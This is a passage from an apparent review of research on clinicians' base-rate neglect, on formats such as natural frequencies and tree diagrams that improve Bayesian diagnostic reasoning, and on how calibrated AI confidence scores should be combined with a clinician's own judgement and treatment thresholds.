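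Doctors who ignored prevalence altogether would interpret a positive mammogram the same way for every woman. *Physician and Nonphysician Estimates of Positive Predictive Value* (Austin, 2019) tested this with 60 general practitioners and 84 business students. Each person read about two women with abnormal mammograms, one who already had symptoms and one without symptoms who was taking part in mass screening. Austin didn't give or ask for the test's sensitivity and specificity, so respondents had no figure to mistake for the positive predictive value.

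Of the general practitioners, 88% gave the woman with symptoms a higher probability of cancer, and only 10% rated the two women equally. Among the business students, 46% saw a difference and 46% saw none. But the practitioners underestimated the gap, putting it at 27 percentage points on average when it was at least 55. Austin concludes that physicians reason better about prevalence than the usual test problems suggest, because those problems give people accuracy figures, which they then confuse with the answer. The large difference between the answers to the mammogram case and the abstract question in the American survey fits that explanation.

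Surgeons also use prior probability in some cases and neglect it in others. Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, gave surgeons eight short scenarios, each with four answers that the researchers had ranked from least to most Bayesian. Of the 142 surgeons who answered at least one scenario, 85% chose the most Bayesian answer at least once and 42% chose the least Bayesian at least once. None chose the most Bayesian answer all eight times. A surgeon's answer to one scenario was a poor predictor of their answer to another.

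In one scenario, a patient had wrist pain after a fall and a 5% chance of a fractured scaphoid, a small wrist bone. A CT scan with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75% then showed a possible fracture. Among 100 such patients, about 28 would have a positive scan and about 24 of those would have no fracture, so the probability of a fracture after a positive scan is 15%. Only 11% of the surgeons chose the answer that matched this, and 35% chose to rely mainly or wholly on the scan.

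The remaining 54% agreed that a positive scan raises the probability of a fracture without making it certain. This is true, but the researchers ranked it below the top answer because it contains no explicit calculation. A surgeon who chose it might have estimated 15% or 60%, and the responses don't show which. The share who neglected the low starting probability is therefore between 35% and 89%.

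Another scenario reversed the situation. The surgeon is 99% sure that bone in an open fracture has died, but a scan with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity comes back negative. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bone is dead is still 84%. Only 28% of surgeons called it high, half called it moderate, and the rest called it low or unlikely. Here, giving the test too much weight led surgeons to underestimate the probability of disease. A general tendency to see disease can't explain this result, but neglect of the starting probability explains the errors in both scenarios.

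The surgeons did much better on a question about identical twins with identical knee scans. One twin had hurt the knee in a soccer game three days earlier, and the other had a desk job and pain that had worsened over months. Half the surgeons chose the answer that the different histories should lead to different diagnoses, and only 1.5% chose to read the scans alike. As in Austin's study, the question presented two patients side by side, which makes it hard to miss that their histories matter. Parisien and colleagues suspect that the design made the question easier than real practice. They also think their volunteers, who were mostly academic and very experienced, probably reason better than surgeons in general.

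Experience may reduce base-rate neglect a little. In *The Effect of On-the-Job Experience on Base-Rate Neglect*, Araujo, Chabris and Meyer (2025) compared medical workers, who regularly see test results turn out right or wrong, with professionals in other fields. More experienced medical workers gave more accurate estimates and adjusted them more when prevalence changed, but experience made no such difference outside medicine. The bias remained common at every level of experience. Among the surgeons, years in practice had no detectable relation to the score.

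### Confidence in wrong answers

Doctors who know they are bad at such estimates can look up the figures or ask someone. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports a French online survey that measured whether respondents recognised this weakness in themselves. The exercise on test results had 681 participants, including 401 medical students and 156 practising physicians. They estimated the chance that a person with a positive COVID-19 antigen test was infected, then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 100.

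The correct answer was 26%, and 15% of respondents came within five points of it. Median confidence was 80. The kind of mistake mattered a good deal:

| Answer given | Share of respondents | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, within 5 points of 26% | 15% | 86 |
| About 90%, the test's sensitivity | 38% | 84 |
| About 99%, the test's specificity | 11% | 93 |
| Any other wrong answer | 36% | 71 |

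The averages come from a statistical model that adjusts for how the question presented its figures. People who made other errors had some sense that something was wrong. Those who gave the sensitivity as the answer were about as confident as those who answered correctly, and those who gave the specificity were even more confident. About 75% of each of these two groups said they would want help in a similar real situation, compared with 84% of those who made other errors.

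Knowing the definition of positive predictive value gave respondents limited protection against misestimating it. A third of those who picked the correct definition still gave the sensitivity when they had to estimate the value. The 73 respondents who probably had more statistical training, such as a mathematics degree or regular research work, did no better than the others at estimating it. Most of the sample were students and all were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for practising doctors. A remedy that clinicians have to ask for would miss about a quarter of those who mistook the sensitivity or specificity for the answer, even if everyone did as they said they would.

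### What a high number might mean

Critics of case surveys have long argued that short written cases leave out information a clinician would use. For *Generating pre-test probabilities* (2004), Attia, Sibbritt and colleagues mailed cases of possible heart disease, deep vein thrombosis and stroke to doctors in Australia and England. *Estimating disease likelihood*, a commentary on that survey, objected that few experienced clinicians would be comfortable estimating the chance of angina in a 65-year-old man knowing only that he had chest pain on exertion. They would also want to know the character of the pain, his risk factors and the examination findings. The commentary also doubted the decision rule that supplied the "correct" answer.

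This objection is somewhat persuasive for the pneumonia and chest-pain cases, but much less so for screening, where the woman has no symptoms or specific risk factors and there is little else to know. Missing details should also make estimates more scattered, with some too low. But the medians in both surveys were too high in every case, so missing details could explain the errors only if respondents consistently assumed signs of illness.

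Clinicians might overestimate the probability of disease if their own patients are sicker than average. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their respondents were residents or academic physicians, who often see populations with more disease. The Istanbul survey partly tests this explanation because its respondents worked in primary care, with an average of 17 years' experience. Their median estimate of the pretest probability of breast cancer was 10%, twice the American figure. Sicker patients can therefore explain some of the American overestimates but are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

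A doctor who literally believed that 10% figure would expect to find cancer in one of every ten symptom-free women she sent for a mammogram, and she would soon see in her own practice that this was wrong. This suggests that some respondents did not mean their numbers as frequencies. One American participant said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". A figure of 50% after a positive mammogram may mean "this needs a biopsy" or "I would not want to miss this". Ataç and colleagues accept that giving extra weight to a screening result can help if it keeps doctors from missing cases, but they warn about the harm of labelling healthy people as ill. Caution can't explain all the results, because the abstract question drew the most inflated answers even though it involved no patient whose disease could be missed. Caution also wouldn't lead surgeons to underestimate the chance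 of dead bone after a negative scan.

The word "positive" also covers a range of findings. A mammogram can show a smooth, well-defined density or a spiky mass, and the spiky mass is much stronger evidence of cancer. The published accuracy figures treat both as positive. A respondent who pictured the spiky mass would be right to answer above 9%, and one who pictured a strikingly abnormal stress test would be right to use a ratio above 2.7. None of the surveys recorded which findings respondents pictured.

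These uncertainties limit what anyone can infer about bedside decisions. Morgan and colleagues asked practitioners what they would do but did not observe them in practice. Respondents also had to state a pretest probability before considering the test result, which many would not do in practice. The published totals for estimates and treatment do not show whether the respondents with the most inflated estimates were the ones who would have treated. The decision to treat also depends on how high a probability the practitioner requires, and antibiotics for suspected pneumonia can be reasonable at a moderate probability.

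For screening tests, the next step may be the same whatever the doctor believes. A positive mammogram leads to further tests whether she puts the chance of cancer at 5% or 50%. Her estimate may affect what she tells the woman while they wait for the results, but the surveys did not ask about that.

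## Experiments that change how test statistics are presented

Most test problems state prevalence, sensitivity and the false-positive rate as percentages. A doctor who gets one wrong may reason poorly about probability or may only struggle with numbers in that form. Researchers can investigate this by giving similar doctors the same facts in different formats. If their accuracy differs between formats, the format explains at least some of the errors.

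### The bowel-cancer problem in two formats

In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf to estimate the PPVs of four diagnostic tests. One was a test for hidden blood in the stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. The prevalence of the cancer was 0.3%, and the test had a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 3%, so the correct PPV was about 5%.

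The 24 physicians who saw these percentages gave answers ranging from 1% to 99%. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) recount in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* that only one came close to the correct figure. The other 24 physicians received the same information as natural frequencies, which are counts of people from one population, and 16 of them answered correctly.

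The table works the problem both ways, using 10,000 people for the counts.

| Step | With percentages | With natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer who test positive | 0.3% × 50% = 0.15% | 15 (stated) |
| People without cancer | 100% − 0.3% = 99.7% | not needed |
| People without cancer who test positive | 99.7% × 3% = 2.99% | about 300 (stated) |
| All positive results | 0.15% + 2.99% = 3.14% | 15 + 300 = 315 |
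| Positive predictive value | 0.15 ÷ 3.14 = 4.8% | 15 ÷ 315 = 4.8% |

A physician given percentages has to do one subtraction and two multiplications to get the last two rows, but the counts already include those calculations. A physician given counts can even ignore the prevalence, because the 15 and the 300 reflect how rare the cancer is. Natural frequencies therefore make base-rate neglect harmless without teaching physicians to avoid it.

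Using whole numbers isn't enough to produce this effect. Suppose the problem said that 50 of every 100 people with cancer test positive, and 3 of every 100 people without it. Both groups are set to 100 people, so the counts no longer show that people without cancer outnumber those with it by more than 300 to 1. Someone who combined the counts as in the table would get 50 ÷ 53, or 94%.

*What are natural frequencies* (Gigerenzer, 2011) describes a Cochrane review that found natural frequencies easier to understand than probabilities, and a journal article from the same year that called them a poor way to communicate the benefits and harms of treatment. Gigerenzer attributes the contradiction to different definitions of "natural frequency".

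The difference between 16 correct answers and 1 is too large to plausibly be chance, even with only 24 physicians in each group. It shows that presenting the statistics as percentages causes much of the error. It is weaker evidence that the physicians could already reason well, because the second group had less reasoning to do.

### How often the format works

Gigerenzer later tested 160 gynaecologists on the meaning of a positive mammogram, and the share who answered correctly rose from 21% to 87%. Hoffrage and colleagues present these figures as a comparison between probabilities and natural frequencies, but Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, reports that the 87% came after the doctors had learned to translate probabilities into natural frequencies. The gain therefore reflects both the format and the lesson, and perhaps practice as well.

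Results without training are usually much lower. McDowell and Jacobs's meta-analysis, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016), covered 35 articles from twenty years of research on medical professionals and the public. On average, 4% of participants solved problems stated in probabilities, and 24% solved problems stated in natural frequencies. The German physicians' 67% on the bowel-cancer problem is far above that average, so it is a poor guide to what the format usually achieves.

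Some people fail to solve problems stated in natural frequencies because they convert the counts back into percentages. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) asked participants to write down their working. One problem described a population of 100,000 in which 10 people were addicted to heroin. All 10 had fresh needle marks, as did 190 of the others, so the chance that a person with needle marks was addicted was 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. Many participants made this conversion and then had to apply the full version of Bayes' rule.

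Weber and colleagues suggest that people keep to the method they learned at school, even when an easier one is available. German schools teach statistics mainly through probabilities, and some students may think that a proper mathematical answer has to use probabilities.

Natural frequencies also help with more complex problems that are closer to clinical work. Hoffrage and colleagues gave medical students problems with three possible test results, three possible diseases, or two or three separate tests. Natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers by an average of 37 percentage points.

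### Tree diagrams

A tree diagram divides a population into people with and without the disease, then divides each group by test result. It can show percentages on the branches or counts at the branching points. Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, compared both kinds of tree with plain text. Each of 111 medical students solved four problems, one in each version, with a calculator and no time limit.

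| Version | Correct answers | Median time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text with probabilities | 6% | 9 min 59 s |
| Tree with probabilities | 22% | 5 min 47 s |
| Text with natural frequencies | 42% | 4 min 13 s |
| Tree with natural frequencies | 60% | 2 min 55 s |

The speed matters because a family doctor has about five minutes for each patient, according to Binder and colleagues. However, the ten-minute figure is very rough because only about seven students solved the text version with probabilities.

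*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* reports two experiments on harder problems, with 388 medical students in all. In one problem, a woman had a positive mammogram followed by a positive ultrasound scan. Of 10,000 women, 76 with cancer and 74 without it test positive both times, so a woman with two positive results has a 51% probability of cancer. Trees with natural frequencies improved performance, especially when the researchers highlighted the relevant branches. Trees with probabilities did not help, although they did in the later study of single tests. The review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports that results for other diagrams also vary.

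Students who volunteer for a reasoning experiment may not be a good guide to practising doctors. *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues, 2015) describes a randomised trial with 874 doctors, most of them in Britain. The doctors read about a patient with a 50% chance of having "Green syndrome", an invented disease. The patient then tested positive on a blood test with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which raises the probability of disease to 86%. Of the doctors who saw only a short text about the test, 11.8% answered correctly, compared with 35.3% of those who also saw a tree diagram with natural frequencies.

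The tree showed 1,000 patients like this one. Of the 500 with the disease, 300 tested positive, and so did 50 of the 500 without it. When asked how many of the patients with a positive result had the disease, 84% of the doctors correctly said 300. Most of them then failed to calculate the probability of disease by dividing 300 by 350, the total number of positive results.

The trial could not test whether a tree reduces base-rate neglect, because the odds before the test were even and a doctor who ignored them could still reach the right answer. The low score with plain text must therefore have had other causes. For example, doctors may have confused the sensitivity with the PPV, which would have led them to answer 60%. Average estimates were below 86% among the doctors who would treat the patient, those who would order a biopsy and those who would do neither. Most of the studies that Whiting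 and colleagues reviewed, which often involved uncommon diseases, found overestimation instead.

### Simulated patients instead of numbers

Doctors can also learn what a test result means by seeing how often it turns out to be right. Armstrong, Spaniol and Persaud (2018), in *Does exposure to simulated patient cases improve accuracy of clinicians' predictive value*, gave 50 physicians at a Toronto hospital, 38 of them residents, a condensed version of this experience. The physicians judged three tests for an invented disease with a prevalence of 6%. For each test, they read a numerical description and, separately, watched a slideshow of 100 patients.

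Each slide stated whether one patient had the disease and whether the test was positive. Matching colours marked a correct result, and different colours marked an incorrect one. Each slide appeared for three seconds, and the physicians could not take notes. For the least specific test, they saw 32 positive results, of which 5 were correct, so the PPV was 16%. The other two tests had PPVs of 33% and 60%.

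After the physicians read the numbers, their estimates of the PPV were off by 32.6 percentage points on average. After the slideshow, the average error was 15.9 points, and they overestimated the PPV much less. The error in their judgements of negative results also fell, from 24.4 to 11.0 points. Residents and qualified doctors did about equally well, and the order of the formats made no detectable difference.

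An average error of 16 points is still large when the true values are 16%, 33% and 60%. The comparison also put written numbers at a disadvantage, because the text gave each count out of a separate hundred. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the slideshow's advantage may come from watching cases or simply from being given natural frequencies. Separating these explanations would require comparing the slideshow with a text that used natural frequencies.

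The physicians may also have had more time with the slides. The paper gives the time for each format as three minutes, but 100 slides at three seconds each would take five minutes. The method also wouldn't suit rare diseases without a much longer slideshow, because at the 0.3% prevalence in the bowel-cancer problem, most sets of 100 randomly chosen patients would include nobody with the disease.

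### Whether the format or the mind is at fault

Psychologists disagree about what these improvements show about human reasoning. Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, describe two "camps". One stresses how a problem is presented, and the other stresses people's general weakness in statistical and logical reasoning. Gigerenzer, who belongs to the first, argues that the format produces the error and that people reason much better when they get the information in a suitable form. He objects to writers who liken reasoning errors to optical illusions and conclude that people can hardly learn to avoid them.

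Gigerenzer's explanation is that humans and other animals learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time, and natural frequencies are the running totals of those cases. Percentages are a recent invention. He and Hoffrage compared the mind to a calculator designed for Arabic numerals, which can do arithmetic but would fail if someone entered Roman numerals.

The main alternative to Gigerenzer's account is the nested-sets account. *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, by Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, tested the two against each other by studying differences between individuals. According to the nested-sets account, counts help because they show how the groups fit inside one another. In the bowel-cancer problem, the 15 people with cancer who test positive are part of the 30 with cancer, who are part of the 10,000. Once people see this, they can work out the answer by deliberate reasoning,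 without any special ability to process counts, so other ways of showing the same structure should also work.

*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews several findings that favour the nested-sets account. Several teams improved reasoning without using frequencies by making the relations between groups explicit. In the meta-analysis, adding a visual aid to problems stated in probabilities raised correct answers from 4% to 26%, about as much as changing to natural frequencies did. Using both raised the figure to 47%. Drawing the people in a diagram more realistically made no difference, although it should help if the mind is tuned to countable individuals.

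People who are better with numbers also do better with natural frequencies, which is hard to explain under the theory that the mind handles counts with little effort. Defenders of the theory reply that such people are better at turning a written problem into a form the mind can use. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also say that their critics confuse natural frequencies with other kinds of frequency, and that their own original 1995 paper already included both the relations between groups and the simpler arithmetic.

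The two accounts now overlap so much that few experiments can separate them. *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* found that people reasoned better when they could move cards showing the information, which neither account easily explains. The improvement occurred with both probabilities and natural frequencies, and the visibility of the groups and the countable layout did not fully explain it.

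Many people succeed after a change of format or a short lesson, which weakens the claim that people cannot reason in this way. But most people in the meta-analysis failed even with natural frequencies, so format isn't the only problem. Prior knowledge and skill with numbers also matter. The nested-sets account seems to explain better why counts help, though both accounts lead to much the same practical advice.

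### How long training lasts

Feufel and colleagues tested whether doctors who know how to convert percentages into counts still benefit from being given the counts. They gave 577 final-year medical students a one-hour class and tested them before and after it.

| Problem | Before the class | After the class |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in probabilities | 36% correct | 64% correct |
| Stated in natural frequencies | 68% correct | 89% correct |

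Students did best with natural frequencies after taking the class. The gap between the rows does not measure the effect of format alone, because one problem asked about poisonous mushrooms and the other about men in a choir. The improvement after the class is easier to interpret, although the students answered the same questions again immediately afterward and there was no untrained group for comparison.

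Longer follow-ups have mostly involved students, and Fenwick and colleagues describe several. In one experiment, by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, people trained in Bayes' rule got about 60% of answers right after training, and people trained in natural frequencies got 75% to 90%. Five weeks later, the Bayes' rule group had fallen to about 20%, while the natural frequencies group had kept most of its gains. But when the researchers offered a reward for good performance, people trained in the rule stayed at around 70%, and some said they had practised to earn it.

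Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage gave medical students a one-hour tutorial and tested them two months later. Of those who had learned to use natural frequencies, 47% answered correctly, compared with 16% of those who had learned the formula for Bayes' rule. Almost none in either group could solve such problems before the tutorial. These figures fit Gigerenzer's remark, in a column for the Association for Psychological Science, that most medical students forget Bayes' rule within weeks of the exam.

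Teaching with natural frequencies did not always produce better results. Sirota and colleagues taught one group with frequencies and another with chances, using diagrams for both. Between 64% and 74% of answers were correct after training and about 55% a week later, and the data favoured the conclusion that the wording made no difference. A good diagram may therefore matter more than the wording. Even in the more successful programmes, many people could no longer solve the problems after a week or two months, and little is known about how much people retain after years of practice.

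### From calculating a probability to reading one

All these formats help people calculate a PPV, but they become unwieldy as findings are added. A tree for one disease and ten yes-or-no findings would end in 2,048 counts, and a tree with 20 findings would end in more than 2 million. Software can combine that many findings without showing the tree, and a calibrated probability of disease would give clinicians the answer directly.

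Two of the experiments came close to supplying that answer. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study by Kunzelmann's team, in which advanced medical students used diagrams that already contained the correct probability among other figures. The students only had to find it, yet 27% to 30% of their answers were wrong with diagrams that used probabilities, compared with 20% with diagrams that used natural frequencies. A confidence score shown alone would remove the need to search, but a clinician would still have to understand what it measured.

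Ben-Shlomo and colleagues gave a third group of doctors a graph with the probability of disease before the test on the horizontal axis and the probability after it on the vertical axis. A doctor could find 50% on the horizontal axis, go up to the curve for a positive result and read off the answer. Only 39.9% answered correctly. Accepting answers within three percentage points, instead of one, made little difference to the comparison between groups, so small errors in reading the graph don't explain the low score. Some doctors may have ignored the graph.

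Doctors who saw the graph were also more likely to say they would treat the patient (65%, compared with 56% of those who saw only text). That difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the doctors' probability estimates, which suggests that the estimates influenced the decisions. But the doctors made those estimates themselves, and the disease was invented, so they had no prior knowledge of it to draw on. None of these experiments gave clinicians a probability calculated by an algorithm and recorded what they did with it, so the gains from better formats do not show that clinicians would use such a number well.

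## How a score should be combined with a clinician's own judgement

A clinician who sees a confidence score has usually examined the patient or read the notes, so she already has her own estimate. Under certain assumptions, Bayes' rule determines how far the score should move that estimate.

### Updating the odds

Suppose a developer calibrates a model on patients of whom 20% have a disease, and the model then gives a new patient a 70% probability of disease. That 70% reflects both the patient's data and the prevalence, since a calibrated model with no information about the patient would give 20%. The patient's data raised the odds of disease from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 2.33 (70 to 30), multiplying them by about 9.3, which is the likelihood ratio of the model's evidence.

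The clinician has separate evidence, which the model did not use, and it leads her to put the patient at 10%, or odds of 0.11. Multiplying those odds by 9.3 gives 1.04, a probability of 51%. Other ways of using the score give quite different answers:

| What the clinician does | Resulting probability |
|---|---|
| Keeps her own estimate | 10% |
| Multiplies her odds by the score's odds (2.33) | 21% |
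| Averages the two probabilities | 40% |
| Multiplies her odds by the model's likelihood ratio (9.3) | 51% |
| Adopts the score | 70% |

The 21% is too low because it counts the disease's low prevalence twice, once in her 10% and once in the model's 70%.

### The same score in another clinic

If the model is moved to a clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, and the clinician knows nothing else about the patient, the starting odds are 1 to 49. Multiplying these odds by 9.3 gives 0.19, so a patient with a score of 70% has a 16% probability of disease. The score implies a false-positive risk of 30%, but the true risk is 84%. In a ward where half the patients have the disease, a patient with the same score would have a 90% probability of disease.

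This calculation assumes that only the prevalence differs between the two clinics. People with the disease must get the same spread of scores in both clinics, and so must people without it. The spectrum effect can break that assumption, for example if the new clinic sees milder cases. If the assumption holds, the likelihood ratio of 9.3 carries over to the new clinic, but the 70% does not.

Software can correct a score for local prevalence before anyone sees it. *Shift Happens* (2021) considers a diagnostic model that is moved to a new country, where its developers can't retrain it but can adjust its outputs to the new mix of diseases. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical image classification tasks and found that a change in prevalence can leave a model with poor calibration, a poor decision rule and misleading published performance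 figures. Its proposed workflow starts by estimating prevalence at the new site and then recalibrates the model. Clinicians still have to know which prevalence a score is based on. If the clinic's software already shows the corrected figure of 16%, correcting again for the rarity of the disease would make the estimate far too low.

### Evidence counted twice

Multiplying the odds is valid only if the clinician's evidence and the model's are independent given the true diagnosis. This means that among people with the disease, those with a sign that alarms the clinician must be no more likely to get a high score than those without it, and the same must hold among people who don't have the disease. The clinician and the model may still agree often, because the evidence each uses is related to the disease.

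*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) considers a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A physician and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83%. The table shows the calculation for 100,000 people and adds the extreme case in which both read the same X-ray and react to the same shadows.

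| | People with the disease whom both flag | People without it whom both flag | Probability of disease after two flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | 49 | 10 | 83% |
| Identical evidence | 70 | 999 | 6.5% |

A physician who treats the AI system's agreement as independent confirmation would estimate the false-positive risk at 17%. If both flags are based on the same evidence, the risk is still over 93%, as it was before she saw the second one.

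Most cases lie between these extremes. Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI system's cues that the physician already has, and model a physician who ignores it, an error known as correlation neglect. Their equations imply that advice improves her estimates on average if she already has less than half of the evidence behind it. Above half, advice makes her estimates worse than no advice would, unless the system has enough new evidence to make up for the double counting. The model is about estimating a quantity, not choosing between "disease" and "no disease", so one half isn't a threshold for clinical decisions. But the model does explain how accurate advice can do harm, and why an AI system that gets better at reading a scan may add little for a radiologist who already reads the same scan well.

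Having software combine the two judgements doesn't remove the problem. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021), Kerrigan and colleagues proposed a method that multiplies the model's probability for each diagnosis by how often the person makes the call she has just made when that diagnosis is true. This method also assumes that, for any given true diagnosis, her call is independent of the model's output. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues proved that the method's results become increasingly miscalibrated as the model approaches the best prediction its data allow. At that point, a person who sees only the same data has nothing to add, but the formula still gives weight to her call.

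Nor is it enough for both parties to be calibrated. In this invented example, the clinician and the model both are:

| Number of patients | Clinician's probability | Model's probability | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 10% | 60 |
| 100 | 10% | 60% | 60 |
| 500 | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The clinician gives 100 patients a 60% chance of disease, and 60 of them have it. She gives another 600 a 10% chance, and 60 of them have it. The model also gives 100 patients 60% and 600 patients 10%, with the same results, but the two never give the same patient 60%. If each diagnoses disease above 50%, each makes 100 mistakes. Averaging their probabilities never gives more than 35%, so it misses all 120 cases and does worse than either alone. Multiplying their odds and correcting for the base rate gives 45% for the patients on whom they disagree, although 60% of them have the disease,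 and leads to the same 120 mistakes.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this weakness is general. Any fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities from two parties into a yes-or-no answer is in some situations less accurate than the worse of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same party. The exception is that it can safely defer to a party who is completely certain, because a calibrated party who reports 0% or 100% is always right. In the example, a better rule would diagnose disease whenever either party says 60%, which would cut the mistakes to 80. But finding that rule requires records of what both parties said about the same patients and how those patients turned out.

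### The probability at which to treat

Even a correct probability doesn't settle what to do. Compared with leaving the patient untreated, treatment brings a benefit if she has the disease and a harm if she doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, the expected gain from treating is p × benefit − (1 − p) × harm. This is positive when p is above the treatment threshold:

Treatment threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

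According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this idea into medicine in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the expected utilities behind it. Thresholds vary widely. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*.

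The threshold determines whether an overestimate matters. Return to the clinic with 2% prevalence, where the patient's probability of disease is 16% and an unwary clinician believes the 70% on the screen:

| Benefit compared with harm | Treatment threshold | Right decision at 16% | Decision if she believes 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times as large | 10% | Treat | Treat |
| 3 times as large | 25% | Don't treat | Treat |
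| Equal | 50% | Don't treat | Treat |
| A quarter as large | 80% | Don't treat | Don't treat |

A clinician's error in estimating a probability changes her decision only when the treatment threshold lies between the true probability and her estimate. The further the true probability is from the threshold, the more damage the error does. If benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%, and treating 100 patients whose true probability is 16% helps 16 and harms 84. If the true probability were 45%, treating would still be wrong, but it would help 45 and harm 55, a much smaller net loss.

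The same reasoning applies to the pneumonia case in Morgan's survey, where the median estimate after a negative chest X-ray was 50% and the evidence supported 10% to 19%. A doctor who thinks the benefit of antibiotics is ten times the harm has a threshold of 9% and would prescribe them with either the median estimate or the evidence-based one. A doctor who thinks the benefit is three times the harm has a threshold of 25%, so she would prescribe them only because of the overestimate.

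*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease when a further test is available. Testing becomes worthwhile at the lower threshold, and the doctor should treat without testing at the upper one. If the doctor overestimates the probability enough to cross the upper threshold, the patient misses a test that might have shown she doesn't have the disease.

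Few doctors could put exact numbers on the harm and benefit of a treatment. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the example of removing both breasts to prevent cancer in a woman with a high-risk gene, where the psychological and social harms are hard to quantify. Two patients with the same calibrated score may therefore need different treatment.

### Why calibration may not be enough

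Few clinicians will multiply odds at the bedside. A simpler habit is to become more willing to treat as the score or their own confidence rises. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) regard this habit as rational, but prove that it can rule out the best policy even when the score is perfectly calibrated.

Their proof begins with six equal-sized groups of patients. The table uses invented probabilities of disease, 100 patients per group and a treatment threshold of 50%.

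| Clinician's confidence before seeing the score | Score 40% | Score 50% | Score 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | no patients |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The score is calibrated. For instance, 120 of the 300 patients with a score of 40% have the disease. The clinician's confidence is also informative, since the share of patients with the disease rises from 20% at low confidence to 50% at medium and 60% at high.

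The best policy is to treat the three groups at 80% and nobody else, which gives 480 of the 600 patients the right treatment. But when the clinician is highly confident, this means treating at a score of 40% and not at 50%. A clinician whose willingness to treat never falls as the score rises can't follow this policy. The best she can do is also treat the high-confidence patients with a score of 50%, which reduces the right decisions to 420. That is still better than the 360 she would get from the score alone or from her confidence alone.

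The problem arises because a calibrated score is right only on average across all the patients who receive it. Among patients about whom the clinician is equally confident, the score may be badly wrong, or higher scores may even go with lower true probabilities. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can persist even when the score is the true probability given everything in the model's data, because the clinician may respond to information outside those data. Their constructed example, which they call stylised, proves that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are.

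The extra condition they propose is human alignment. The actual probability of disease must never fall when the score and the clinician's confidence both rise, or when one rises and the other stays the same. If this holds, a clinician with the simple habit can follow the best policy, and if it nearly holds, she can come close. The condition is met if the score and her confidence are independent evidence and each is informative in the right direction, because each multiplies the odds of disease by a larger factor as it rises. Alignment is a weaker requirement than independence, so it can also hold when the two share evidence.

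One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the score separately at each level of the clinician's confidence. In the table, a highly confident clinician would then see 80% instead of 40%, and 20% instead of 50%. The software needs her confidence level before it shows a score, and enough past cases at every level. The new score already includes her judgement, so she should compare it directly with the treatment threshold. Multiplying her own odds by it would count her evidence twice.

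### Tests of alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for the effect in 15,063 existing predictions by 471 Americans, who had dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, recognised cities and guessed incomes with a model's help. Whatever their initial confidence, people raised their estimates more when the score was higher, consistent with the theory's assumption. Seeing the score improved their predictions in all four tasks, but they outperformed the model only in recognising cities, where alignment was best. The tasks differed in many other ways, so the researchers advised caution.

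In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran a controlled experiment in which 703 participants played a card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card picked at random from the pile was red or black. The player then saw a calibrated score for red and could change the guess. The researchers varied alignment by skewing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, when a pile had more red cards than the score implied, the visible cards tended to have a smaller share of red cards than the pile.

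Players whose first guess was poor finally made the best guess more often in the better-aligned groups, by at least 15 percentage points. It is hard to attribute all of this difference to alignment, because the groups saw different cards. In the least aligned group, the score also conflicted with poor first guesses less often, so it gave players fewer chances to correct them.

A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison, because it differed from the least aligned group only in the scores it saw. Its cards were skewed in the same way, but the researchers had multicalibrated the scores using other players' data. The largest alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and players made the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong among players whose first guess was right and weak among those whose first guess was wrong. The measured benefit is small, though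 the researchers expect more from finer calibration with more data.

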